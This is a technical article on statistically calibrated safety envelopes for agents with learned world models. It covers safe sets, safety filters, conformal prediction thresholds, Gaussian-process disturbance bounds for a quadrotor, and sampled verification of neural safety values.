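# Statistically calibrated safety envelopes for agents with learned world models

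## Safe sets, learned models and conformal thresholds

A safety envelope is the set of states from which an agent can still avoid a specified failure, together with a rule that keeps the agent inside that set. Control engineers compute envelopes for vehicles and robots from equations of motion. Many newer agents have no such equations and rely instead on a world model, a model trained on recorded experience to predict the next state or observation from the current one and an action. Some world models predict in a compressed internal representation, called the latent, and never produce a position or speed that an engineer could read. An envelope computed from a world model inherits the model's errors, and when the model is too optimistic, the envelope includes unsafe states.

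Calibration measures those errors and leaves room for them. The designer keeps some data out of training, records how far the model's predictions miss on them, and uses that record to set a safety margin. Conformal prediction provides the rule for setting the margin. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others in 1998 and 1999. The margin has a stated probability of being wide enough, even if the model is poor or its errors don't follow a bell curve. The proof requires the held-out cases to resemble the new ones in a precise sense, and an agent that acts on its own predictions can easily break that condition. Researchers have combined envelopes with conformal thresholds for quadrotors, robot arms and cars, and for language models that shop, call software tools and operate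 phones.

### A car and a wall

A car drives straight toward a wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 100/10 = 10 m. At 8 m from the wall, the car hasn't hit anything, but no action can prevent the crash. An action that violates no safety constraint now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

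The failure set contains the states that count as harm, here every state in which the front of the car is past the face of the wall. The safe set (the safety envelope) contains the states from which some sequence of actions avoids the failure set. A state in this example consists of the car's distance from the wall and its speed. A car 8 m away at 10 m/s is outside the safe set because it needs 10 m to stop. At the same distance and 5 m/s, it needs only 2.5 m and is inside. At 20 m/s it would need 40 m. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compute the safe set of a small simulated car on a race track and find that it also shrinks as speed rises, moving inward from the edges of the track.

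The safety value of a state is the agent's smallest distance to failure when it follows the best possible policy from that state. At 10 m/s and 12 m from the wall, the best policy brakes at once and stops with 2 m to spare, so the value is 2 m. At the same speed and 8 m from the wall, the value is −2 m, counting distances past the wall's face as negative. The safe set is the set of states whose value is zero or more.

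To compute the value, let d(s) be the distance to failure in state s and f(s, a) the state that follows when the agent takes action a. In discrete time the safety value satisfies

V(s) = min{ d(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

The maximum selects the best available action. The minimum keeps the smallest margin along the trajectory, so recovering after a collision does not raise the value. With one-second steps, full braking from 8 m at 10 m/s leaves the car 0.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s after the first step, and at rest 2 m past the face after the second. The final state has value −2, so the state before it has value min{0.5, −2} = −2, and the starting state has value min{8, −2} = −2 despite its 8 m of clearance.

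A safety filter is a monitor that passes an agent's proposed action or replaces it with a fallback action. It passes the action if the safety value V of the next state is zero or more. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback policy, which takes the action with the highest safety value. Suppose the car is 25 m from the wall at 10 m/s and its planner proposes to coast at every step. One second of coasting leaves 15 m, where the value is 5 m, so the filter passes it. Another second would leave 5 m, where the value is −5 m, so the filter rejects the proposal and brakes with 15 m left. The car stops 5 m short of the wall.

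A filter that switches in this way interferes as rarely as possible, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can make the motion erratic when the planner keeps steering toward the boundary. A common alternative, the control barrier function, adjusts each action by the smallest amount that keeps the state safe. The fallback does not have to be the best possible policy. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) counts a state as recoverable if a given fallback avoids the failure set for a fixed number of steps and ends in a region that it never leaves, such as the states in which a car is at rest. The recoverable states form part of the safe set, sometimes a small part, because a better policy might keep the agent safe from states where this fallback fails.

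The classical method computes the safety value on a grid over all state variables, so the computation grows exponentially with their number. A check that takes less computation uses the reachable tube, the set of states a system may occupy at each step of a horizon, given its start and its policy. Suppose the car starts 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s and brakes at once, with a deceleration known only to lie between 4 and 5 m/s². After one second it is between 7 and 7.5 m from the wall, after two seconds it is between 3 and 5 m away, and it stops with at least 2.5 m left. No part of the tube touches the failure set, so this policy is safe from this start. If the tube did touch the wall, a crash might still be avoidable. Another policy might prevent it, and the outer bounds that engineers compute for a tube also tend to widen along the horizon beyond what the system can really do.

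### When the next state is a prediction

If a learned world model supplies the next state instead of the true f, the same recursion gives the safety value under the model. Suppose the model has learned a deceleration of 5.5 m/s² when the true value is 5 m/s². It predicts a stopping distance of 9.1 m, so a car 9.5 m from the wall seems to have 0.4 m to spare. The car's true safety value is −0.5 m, but a filter built on this model would allow the action that puts it in that state.

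Small errors also grow. A world model that looks several steps ahead usually feeds each prediction back in as the input to the next one. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on learned quadrotor models, locates the trouble in the inputs: after the first step the model is working from a state that already lies off the true path, so it adds a new error to a shifted starting point. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the standard bound. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which the model can stretch the difference between two input states (its Lipschitz constant). If the error after k steps is e(k), then

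e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε,

that is, the old error stretched by L plus a new one. Since e(0) = 0, the error after K steps is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)).

With a one-step error of 1 cm over 20 steps, the bound is about 5 cm for L = 0.8, 20 cm for L = 1 and 1.87 m for L = 1.2. The value of L depends on the system, and according to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), it is usually above 1 when a robot makes and breaks contact with objects. That paper trains a model to predict the distant state in one jump, which removes the feedback loop, though it notes that the jump becomes harder to learn as the horizon grows. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the other remedies, including model ensembles and shorter horizons, and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

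The bound is a worst case, and in practice errors may partly cancel. A bigger problem is that ε must bound the error at every state the prediction passes through. Testing a neural network gives its typical error on states like those in the test set, not its largest error over all the states where a planner might use a prediction.

A planner compares many candidate action sequences and keeps the one with the best predicted result, which favors sequences whose results the model overrates. This happens even when the model is unbiased. For example, suppose ten routes all clear an obstacle by exactly 1 m, and the model predicts each clearance with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The planner takes the route with the largest predicted clearance, which is about 1.77 m on average, although the true clearance is still 1 m. Statisticians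 call this effect the optimizer's curse. *SAFER* (2026), a study of planning for autonomous driving, proves a version of it for world models and notes that the overrated candidates are typically the ones that the training data do not cover.

There is good evidence that the effect is large enough to matter. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier, less optimized plan had solved. In *CriticJEPA* (2026), up to 90 rounds of optimization for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze improved the model's own score for the plan much more than the result of executing it.

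The evidence does not single out planners that follow the model's gradients, although these can exploit fine details of the learned function. The seven failing combinations used planners that only sample and compare, and *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured nearly the same optimism in every planner it compared, with predicted returns exceeding the delivered ones by about 2 units. Part of that gap arose because the study had fitted its value estimates to the upper end of the observed returns.

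These measurements concern progress toward a goal rather than collisions, but the same mechanism applies to safety because the recursion for the safety value takes a maximum over actions. When run on a learned model, the recursion selects the escape route with the highest predicted value at each step, and some of those routes would not work in the real environment. A low average prediction error does not prevent this. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, accordingly treats prediction accuracy and usefulness for decisions as separate properties.

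### Split conformal prediction

Nobody can state the largest error of a neural network over all states. It is much easier to find a threshold that the error exceeds only with a known frequency, and split conformal prediction does this. The name refers to splitting the data into a part for training and a part for calibration. The procedure, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set it out, has these steps:

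1. Train the model on the first part of the data, then freeze it.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits what happened. For the car it could be the distance in meters between the predicted and the actual stopping point.
3. Compute the score on each of the n cases in the calibration set, the held-out data that serve only to choose the threshold.
4. Choose an error level α, sort the scores, and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up.
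5. For a new case, treat every outcome whose score is at most q as possible.

The guarantee is that the score of a new case is at most q with probability at least 1 − α.

With 99 braking tests and α = 0.1, (99+1)(1−0.1) = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 m, the filter now passes an action only if the model predicts at least 0.8 m to spare after an emergency stop. The car at 9.5 m no longer passes, because its predicted margin was 0.4 m.

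The guarantee depends on the assumption of exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy it. When the new error and the 99 calibration errors are ranked from smallest to largest, exchangeability makes the new error equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks (leaving ties aside). The new error is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error exactly when it holds one of the first 90 ranks, which has probability 90/100. This result does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model.

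The same ranking explains the "+1" in the formula. With 10 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the formula gives ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, so the threshold is the largest of the ten errors. A new error falls at or below it with probability 10/11, about 91 percent, which meets the 90 percent target. Without the "+1", the threshold would be the 9th smallest error, and the probability would be 9/11, about 82 percent.

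The guarantee still holds when the model is bad, but the threshold becomes large. If the model can predict a car's stopping point only to within 50 m, the car would have to stay at least that far from every wall. The choice of score also affects the size of the threshold. The absolute error in the example penalizes predictions that were too pessimistic as well as those that were too optimistic. A score that counts only the meters by which the car overshot its predicted stopping point would usually give a smaller margin for the same protection.

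The guarantee limits how often the filter passes an action and also underestimates the stopping distance by more than the margin. It does not ensure that 90 percent of the passed actions are safe. If the filter passes only one proposal in five, the errors permitted in 10 percent of all cases could make up half of those it passes. Using the calibration data for any other purpose also invalidates the guarantee. In an exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, for example, a designer loses the coverage guarantee by fitting two models and keeping the one with the smaller calibration error.

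Exchangeability is hard to satisfy for a moving agent, because successive prediction errors along one trajectory depend on each other, and their order carries information since later errors tend to be larger. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) point out that the naive fix, calibrating every time step separately and adding up the error probabilities, can make the bounds overly conservative. Another fix is to treat each whole trajectory as one case with one score. Both fixes require new trajectories to come from the same distribution as the calibration trajectories, and a filter that changes the agent's behavior also changes that distribution (policy-induced shift).

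### How many cases, and what the probability covers

The threshold exists only if the calibration set is large enough. The formula asks for the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of n scores, so (n+1)(1−α) must not exceed n. Rearranged, this is α(n+1) ≥ 1, or

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

An error level of 0.1 requires at least 9 calibration cases, 0.01 requires 99 and 0.001 requires 999. With fewer, the threshold is infinite by convention, so every outcome counts as possible and a filter that must exclude failure rejects every action. The step-by-step repair for trajectories quickly raises the number required. Spreading a total error of 0.1 over 20 time steps leaves 0.005 for each step, which then needs 199 cases.

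Having just enough calibration cases still leaves a problem, because the 90 percent guarantee is only for marginal coverage. It holds on average over both calibration sets and new cases, as if the designer drew a fresh calibration set for every prediction. In practice, the designer collects one set, computes one threshold and deploys it for months. The coverage of that threshold may be above or below 90 percent, and the designer cannot tell which.

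For independent draws with continuous scores, the exact distribution of coverage across calibration sets is known. In the example of 99 errors, the coverage of the realized threshold follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, a bell-like curve on the interval from 0 to 1. This again follows from the ranking, because if each score is replaced by the fraction of the population below it, the 99 scores become 99 uniform random numbers, and the 90th smallest has this distribution. Its mean is 90/100 = 0.90 and its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2) = 0.09/101, so its standard deviation is about 0.03. Roughly one calibration set in seventeen therefore produces a threshold that covers less than 85 percent of new cases. The standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes; at α = 0.1, coverage then typically lies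 between 0.88 and 0.92.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that with 100 calibration cases and α = 0.05, the realized coverage falls short of 95 percent for 43.6 percent of calibration sets. Someone certifying a single machine with one such set therefore has a nearly even chance of missing the target coverage.

Training-conditional coverage addresses this by guaranteeing coverage, with a stated confidence 1 − δ, for the calibration set actually drawn. The designer gets this guarantee by choosing a threshold higher in the sorted list of errors. In the example with 99 errors, taking the 95th smallest instead of the 90th ensures at least 90 percent coverage with more than 95 percent confidence. This widens the margin, and the guarantee requires more calibration cases. The smallest usable n is ln δ / ln(1−α), rounded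 up, which for α = δ = 0.05 is 59, compared with 19 for the marginal guarantee. The cases must also be independent draws from one distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability, because the argument relies on the quantiles of the calibration scores approaching the true quantiles as the number of cases grows.

Neither guarantee ensures coverage for any particular kind of case. Suppose 90 percent of braking tests take place on dry roads and 10 percent on wet ones, and the threshold covers every dry stop and no wet stop. Coverage is 90 percent, as promised, but the car hits the wall every time the road is wet. A designer who knows that wet roads differ can calibrate wet and dry roads separately, given enough cases of each. Guaranteeing coverage in every individual situation is impossible without further assumptions about the distribution.

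### Misses and false alarms

The braking example calibrated the error of a prediction. Many filters instead give each proposed action a danger score and reject the action when the score reaches a threshold. Such a filter can miss, by accepting an unsafe action, or raise a false alarm, by rejecting a safe one. The cases in the calibration set determine which of these two errors the conformal argument controls.

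To bound misses, the designer calibrates on actions known to be unsafe. Mootz and colleagues set the threshold at the ⌊δ(n+1)⌋-th smallest danger score among n held-out unsafe actions, where δ now stands for the tolerated miss rate. With 99 unsafe actions and δ = 0.1, this is the 10th smallest score. A new unsafe action is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so the probability that it scores below the threshold and is missed is at most 10 percent. The minimum of 1/δ − 1 cases applies here too, but it is harder to meet because every case has to be a hazard. A miss rate of one in a thousand requires 999 hazards. A simulator can produce that many given enough time, but collecting them may be impossible when the accidents involve people or money.

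To bound false alarms, the designer calibrates on safe actions and sets the threshold so that only a fraction α of their scores exceed it. This bound is the easier one to obtain because safe data are plentiful. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate the method with a detector of unfamiliar inputs, setting its threshold so that it wrongly discards no more than 5 percent of familiar ones.

One threshold can meet both targets only if the score separates safe from unsafe actions well enough. Suppose the 10th smallest score among the unsafe actions is 0.4, while a tenth of the safe actions score above 0.7. The threshold must then be at most 0.4 to keep misses under 10 percent, but about 0.7 or more to keep false alarms under 10 percent. Calibration cannot satisfy both requirements, so meeting them takes a better score or a world model whose latent retains the information that distinguishes safe from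 unsafe actions.

A bound on misses protects whatever the failure set is meant to protect, such as a pedestrian or a bank balance, but a filter can satisfy it by rejecting every action, which leaves the agent unable to do its work. A bound on false alarms protects the agent's ability to work, but a filter with a guaranteed false-alarm rate of 5 percent may still accept every unsafe action.

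## A quadrotor whose model error is bounded by a Gaussian process

Engineers combined safe sets with learned dynamics before they turned to conformal prediction. A safe set computed from very cautious assumptions protects a robot that learns by trial and error, but leaves it little room to learn. *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) proposed estimating the model's error from data, so that the safe set could grow where the model proved accurate. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) extended the method and tested it in flight on quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors. Later work has kept the basic design and mostly changed how it bounds the error.

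### From flight data to an error bound

The safety analysis covers only vertical flight, because an onboard controller keeps the vehicle steady sideways. The state consists of altitude and vertical speed, and the failure set contains every state below the floor or above a ceiling at 2.8 m. The nominal model, an approximate model that the designer writes down in advance, gives the vertical acceleration as

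acceleration = k·u + c + w(s).

Here u is the thrust command, between 0 and 1, and c includes gravity. Fisac and colleagues determined the constants by running the motors with the vehicle on a scale. The disturbance w(s) is the part of the acceleration that the nominal model leaves out, such as aerodynamic effects. It is unknown and may vary with the state.

A motion-capture system tracks the vehicle during flight. Subtracting the predicted acceleration from the observed one gives a residual, which is a noisy measurement of w at the vehicle's current state. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, extends these measurements to states the vehicle has not visited. Its kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two states are correlated. Fisac and colleagues used a kernel whose correlation decreases smoothly with distance.

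Suppose, for example, that before any flight, w has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m/s² at every state. The vehicle then measures w exactly at one state and gets −0.5 m/s². At another state whose correlation with the first is ρ, the Gaussian process gives a mean of −0.5ρ and a standard deviation of √(1−ρ²). For a nearby state with ρ = 0.98, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.88 to −0.10 m/s². For a distant state with ρ = 0, it still runs from −1.96 to 1.96 m/s².

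The method computes such an interval at every point of a grid over the state space and uses it as the disturbance set D(s), the range of model errors it will protect the vehicle against. The intervals are wide at unvisited states, so the analysis is cautious there.

### A game between controller and disturbance

The safety value now has to allow for every disturbance in D(s). In discrete time, with d(s) again the distance to failure, the recursion becomes

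V(s) = min{ d(s), max over a of min over w in D(s) of V(f(s, a, w)) }.

This is a game in which the controller picks actions to maximize the smallest distance to failure and an opponent picks disturbances to minimize it. Real model errors aren't chosen to cause a crash, but a vehicle that survives the worst disturbance in the set also survives the others.

Suppose full thrust decelerates a falling quadrotor at 4 m/s² under the nominal model. At 2 m/s, the quadrotor needs 0.5 m to stop. If the disturbance can be anything within ±1.5 m/s², the worst case leaves only 2.5 m/s² of braking, and the stopping distance rises to 0.8 m. If the interval from −0.88 to −0.10 m/s² applies at every state on the way down, the distance is 0.64 m. The flight data therefore allow the quadrotor to use 16 cm of altitude that the ±1.5 m/s² bound ruled out.

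For continuous motion, f gives the rate of change of the state, and the recursion turns into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

min{ d(s) − V(s,t), ∂V/∂t + max over a of min over w in D(s) of ∇V·f(s, a, w) } = 0.

The first term keeps the value from exceeding the current distance to failure. The second is the rate at which the value changes along the trajectory when both sides play optimally. A solver starts from V = d at the end of the horizon and works backward in time until the values stop changing.

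As in the braking example, the filter intervenes only at the edge of the safe set, where it now applies the action with the best worst-case effect on V. In theory, any action that keeps V from falling would be enough, as Fisac and colleagues note, but they chose the strongest one because the extra distance helps if the model is wrong.

They also proved that the error bound need not be correct everywhere. For any α ≥ 0, the fallback policy can keep the vehicle in states with V ≥ α if D(s) contains the true disturbance wherever V = α. A quadrotor with a value of 0.5 m is therefore protected if the bound holds all along the surface V = α for at least one α between 0 and 0.5 m. Intervening earlier leaves more of these surfaces between the vehicle and the floor.

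### Checking the bound in flight

Solving the game again takes seconds or longer, and the vehicle keeps collecting measurements in the meantime. The online check uses these measurements to update the Gaussian process and compute the probability that the true disturbance at the current state lies inside the old D(s). This probability starts at 95 percent. If it falls below a chosen threshold, the fallback policy takes over, even if the vehicle is far from the edge of the safe set.

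In the example, suppose new residuals move the estimated mean from −0.49 to −0.80 m/s² while the standard deviation stays at 0.2. The probability that w lies between −0.88 and −0.10 drops to about 66 percent. With a threshold of 80 percent, the filter would intervene, then return control to the learning controller once confidence recovers.

This local check bounds the probability that the fallback policy can keep the safety value from falling at the current state, but it does not bound the probability of a crash. Fisac and colleagues also derived a global version, which tracks the probability that D(s) is right everywhere on a surface of equal safety value. Numerical methods could evaluate that joint probability at only about 25 points, so the experiments used the local check.

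### Three experiments

Fisac and colleagues first tested the filter alone, with a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s². The quadrotor started in midair with every weight of its learned controller set to zero, and it fell. At the edge of the safe set the filter commanded full thrust, and the vehicle came to a hover just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the learned controller made the vehicle climb, and by 60 seconds the vehicle was roughly following a path that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The overrides slowed the learning because data from an override show little about how the learned controller would have flown.

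In the next experiment, the vehicle started with the same bound and switched after 10 seconds of flight to one from a Gaussian process. The new safe set was too large because the interval fitted to 10 seconds of data was too narrow. Measured disturbances kept approaching the edge of the nominal 95 percent interval, and the online check repeatedly overrode the controller and kept the vehicle away from the floor. Without this check, the filter would have relied on the faulty interval. A refit on 20 seconds of data produced a smaller safe set, and the check did not intervene again.

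The last experiment introduced a disturbance that the designers had deliberately left out of the model. A lighter quadrotor flew a slow up-and-down path with a fixed bound of ±2 m/s², which was ample for still air. After about 45 seconds, the experimenters switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upward. The vehicle used thrust to stay level in the airflow, which disturbed its vertical motion. It hit the ground repeatedly without the online check. When the check was on, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the vehicle out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

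The fan's effect grew as the vehicle descended, so the mismatch appeared while there was still room to climb. A sudden gust near the floor would give less warning. The flights show that the mechanism can work on real hardware, but there were too few to estimate how often it would fail.

### What the 95 percent depends on

The interval at each state has a 95 percent probability of containing the disturbance if the disturbance function is a random draw from the assumed Gaussian process. *Online scalable Gaussian processes with conformal prediction for guaranteed coverage* (2024) states that such intervals are well calibrated only if the function has the properties the model specifies, such as smoothness. If the kernel assumes too much correlation between distant states, the intervals are too narrow where data are sparse.

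Other error bounds for Gaussian processes assume the function is fixed rather than random, but they require an upper limit on its norm, a measure of its complexity relative to the kernel. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers cannot currently derive such a limit from what they typically know about a system, and cites experiments in which a wrong limit led to significant safety violations. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that even the right family of kernels may not be enough if its settings are wrong. Fisac and colleagues refitted those settings to each new batch of flight data, so a short or unrepresentative flight could distort both the estimate and its stated uncertainty.

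The 95 percent also applies to each state separately, while the game uses the bounds at many states at once. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on a simulated system with two state variables. The method needs no nominal model and fits a Gaussian process to the whole dynamics. It draws 1,000 functions from the fitted process and records each one's largest deviation from the mean on the grid, in standard deviations. It then ranks these 1,000 numbers to choose the width of the bound. Covering the entire grid with 90 percent probability required 4.73 standard deviations, whereas about 2.1 would be enough at a single point.

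The ranking follows the same rule as split conformal prediction, but the scores come from functions the Gaussian process generated, so if the process is wrong, the threshold is wrong too. On a second system, which did not match the assumed process, Oh and colleagues recovered 92.4 percent of the true safe set with a smooth kernel and 57.0 percent with a rougher one. Both computed sets lay inside the true one, so in that case the rougher kernel made the result more conservative but not unsafe.

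In *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024) trained several neural networks instead of a Gaussian process and used a multiple of their disagreement as the disturbance bound. This allowed the error to depend on the action as well as the state, a possibility the quadrotor analysis had excluded. The resulting safe set is valid if the bound contains the true error at every state, but the bound can be too small where the networks agree on a wrong prediction.

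### Calibrating the bound on held-out data

Conformal calibration removes the need for a correct prior and kernel. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) trains one network to predict the motion and another to estimate how the first network's error varies with state and action. Weighted conformal prediction then scales the estimated error into a bound that holds with high probability. The method still assumes some smoothness, in that it takes nearby states and actions to have similar errors.

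A conformal bound can also enter the Hamilton–Jacobi game directly. In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) did this for a simulated vehicle with known dynamics but noisy position sensors, so they calibrated the error in the state estimate rather than in a learned model. They scored each run by its largest estimation error at any sampling time. From 500 runs at α = 0.05, they obtained a radius of 0.0742. They enlarged the obstacles by this radius plus an allowance for error growth between samples, and also used the radius to set the largest disturbance allowed in the game. The vehicle stayed safe in more than 95 percent of runs.

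The method assumes that calibration and test runs are exchangeable instead of relying on a kernel assumption, so its guarantee can fail when the policy changes the distribution of the data. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore recorded their calibration runs with the filter switched on and repeated the calibration until the radius stopped changing. The repetition had no effect in their example because the control input cancels out of the estimation error, but this doesn't happen in most learned models. Their guarantee is also only marginal, which means that it holds on average over calibration and test runs but may not hold for a particular calibration set or starting state.

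Calibration would not have protected the quadrotor from the fan either. Flights in still air are not exchangeable with flights in the fan's airflow, so a threshold computed from the still-air flights could have been as wrong as the fixed bound of ±2 m/s². The online check protected the quadrotor, and a threshold set before the flight does not replace that check.

### The cost of the grid

Calibration does not change how much computation the game requires, as Jahanshahi and Chen acknowledge for their own method. A grid with 101 points per state variable has 10,201 points for two variables, more than 10⁸ for four and more than 10¹² for six. Storing one number per point for six variables takes several terabytes, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). The overview by Wang and colleagues puts the practical limit on standard hardware at about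 six variables, with coarser grids. Their race car has five variables and a grid of about 159 million points.

A quadrotor that can also move sideways and tilt exceeds this limit. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) simulated a quadrotor with ten state variables. At 50 points per variable, the full grid would have about 10¹⁷ points, and at their estimate of a millisecond per point, the solution would take about three million years. Near hover, the equations split into two independent systems of four variables and one of two, which reduced the time to update the safe set to about three hours. Starting from the previous solution and refining a coarse grid reduced it to about two minutes.

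That saving depends on equations that separate, which they don't in a learned model where every variable affects every other. Faster hardware helps within the limit. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that runs in real time on the robot. Going far beyond the limit requires giving up the grid. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to approximate the safety value on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions, but the approximation adds its own error, even when the dynamics are known exactly.

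## A neural safety value corrected by sampled rollouts

A neural network can represent a safety value without a grid. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trains a network to output the safety value for a given state and time. One of its test systems has three vehicles, two of them evading the third. Each vehicle has a position in the plane and a heading, which gives nine state variables in total. The network trained in 20 hours, while a grid with 101 points per variable would have about 10¹⁸ points.

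The network's output is only approximate, so some states it marks as safe are unsafe. Albert Lin and Somil Bansal proposed estimating how many by starting the system in thousands of randomly chosen "safe" states, running the network's policy from each, and counting the failures.

### Training on the equation itself

No correct safety values for a nine-variable system are available as training data, so DeepReach trains on the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, whose left side is zero when the value is correct. At each training step, it draws random states, evaluates the left side from the network's output and its derivatives, and adjusts the weights to bring it closer to zero. Because some useless functions, such as a constant, can also satisfy the equation, a second loss term penalizes any gap between the value and the distance to failure at the end of the horizon, where the two must agree.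 Training starts there and works backward in time.

The loss contains derivatives, so the network has to learn the slopes of the value function as well as its values. Common networks are built from straight-line pieces, so their slopes jump from one constant to another. Bansal and Tomlin used sine functions instead, which cut the error by about a factor of ten. On a three-variable pursuit problem that a grid can also solve, the learned set had a volume error of 0.43 percent. Training took 16 hours for that problem and 25 hours for one with ten variables. Bansal and Tomlin don't expect training time to grow this slowly for every system, but they suspect that the value functions of many common robots have a simple underlying structure that a network can exploit.

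### Why the learned safe set is too large

A small training loss means the equation nearly holds at typical states. Near the edge of the safe set, a slight error in the value can change its sign and admit an unsafe state.

The fallback policy adds another error because it follows the gradient of the learned value, and it fails from some states where a perfect policy would avoid failure. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026), for example, shows trajectories under a DeepReach controller drifting into the obstacle they were supposed to avoid.

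Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct both errors with a single number. They look for the highest learned value of any state from which the learned policy fails, and keep only the states above it. If that threshold is exact, every remaining state is safe, since the policy itself supplies a sequence of actions that avoids failure. Finding the exact threshold would require a search over all states, so they estimate it by sampling:

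1. Draw N random states whose learned value exceeds the current threshold.
2. Roll out the learned policy from each one and record whether it enters the failure set.
3. If any rollout fails, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failures and return to step 1 with new states.
4. Stop at the first batch without a failure.

In their tests this took three or four rounds. To test the correction on a poorly trained network, Lin and Bansal stopped training early on a task in which a car with three state variables had to avoid a circle. The threshold rose to 0.37, and about three of a million new states from the corrected set failed. For a fully trained network on the same task, the threshold was −0.0016. That network had slightly underestimated the safe set, so the correction enlarged it. For three cars with nine state variables in total, the correction removed 26 percent of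 the learned safe set, and about five of a million new states failed.

### From a count of failures to a guarantee

Suppose a fraction p of the states in the proposed safe set leads to failure. If the N sampled states are independent, the number of failures among them follows a binomial distribution. A set with p above some limit ε would produce k or fewer failures with a probability of at most

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)^(N−i),

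where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, require this sum to be at most β. They can then state with confidence 1 − β that no more than a fraction ε of the set is unsafe. (The "reachable tube" in their title is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, so the proposed safe set is everything outside it.)

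With no failures, only the term (1−ε)^N remains. For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.001, the condition is 0.999^N ≤ 0.001, so N must be at least ln 0.001 / ln 0.999 = 6,904.3. If 6,905 rollouts all succeed, the designer has 99.9 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of the set is unsafe. The same formula gave 59 calibration cases for α = δ = 0.05. The 2022 method used a simpler but looser rule, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), which requires 15,816 samples for the same ε and β.

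High confidence requires few extra rollouts because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶, which makes a misleading sample practically impossible. Dividing ε by ten, however, takes about ten times as many rollouts.

A set can still be certified if a few sampled states fail, but this takes more samples. At the same ε and β, one failure raises the requirement to about 9,230 samples and ten failures raise it to about 24,100. If no failures were allowed, a single failure at a state with a high learned value would force the threshold up to that value and discard every state below it, most of them safe. For the three cars, accepting some failures increased the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81 and lowered the guaranteed safe fraction from 99.999 to 99.974 percent. That is a good trade for many uses, but the certified set is then known to contain failures.

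### Two theories, one calculation

The 2023 paper derives this bound twice. Scenario optimization, a method from control engineering, chooses a design that satisfies a constraint in every sampled scenario except a few that the designer discards. It then bounds the probability that a new scenario violates the constraint. In the simplest case, the design is the smallest number g that is at least as large as all but r of the scores, which is the (r+1)-th largest score.

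Split conformal prediction selects a score from the same sorted list. In the braking example, with 99 errors and α = 0.1, the threshold was the 90th smallest, which is also what scenario optimization gives after discarding the nine largest. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) shows that, for both methods, the fraction of new scores above the threshold follows a Beta(r+1, N−r) distribution, and the probability that this fraction exceeds ε is the binomial sum above with k = r. Lin and Bansal apply this result to safety by scoring each rollout by its smallest distance to failure with the sign reversed, so failures score zero or more.

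O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, object that the scenario theorem requires the designer to fix the number of discarded samples in advance, whereas Lin and Bansal set it by counting failures afterward. They are right about the proof, but the bound still holds if the designer chose the set before drawing the samples. In that case it is the ordinary exact confidence limit for a proportion, which does not require the number of failures to be fixed in advance.

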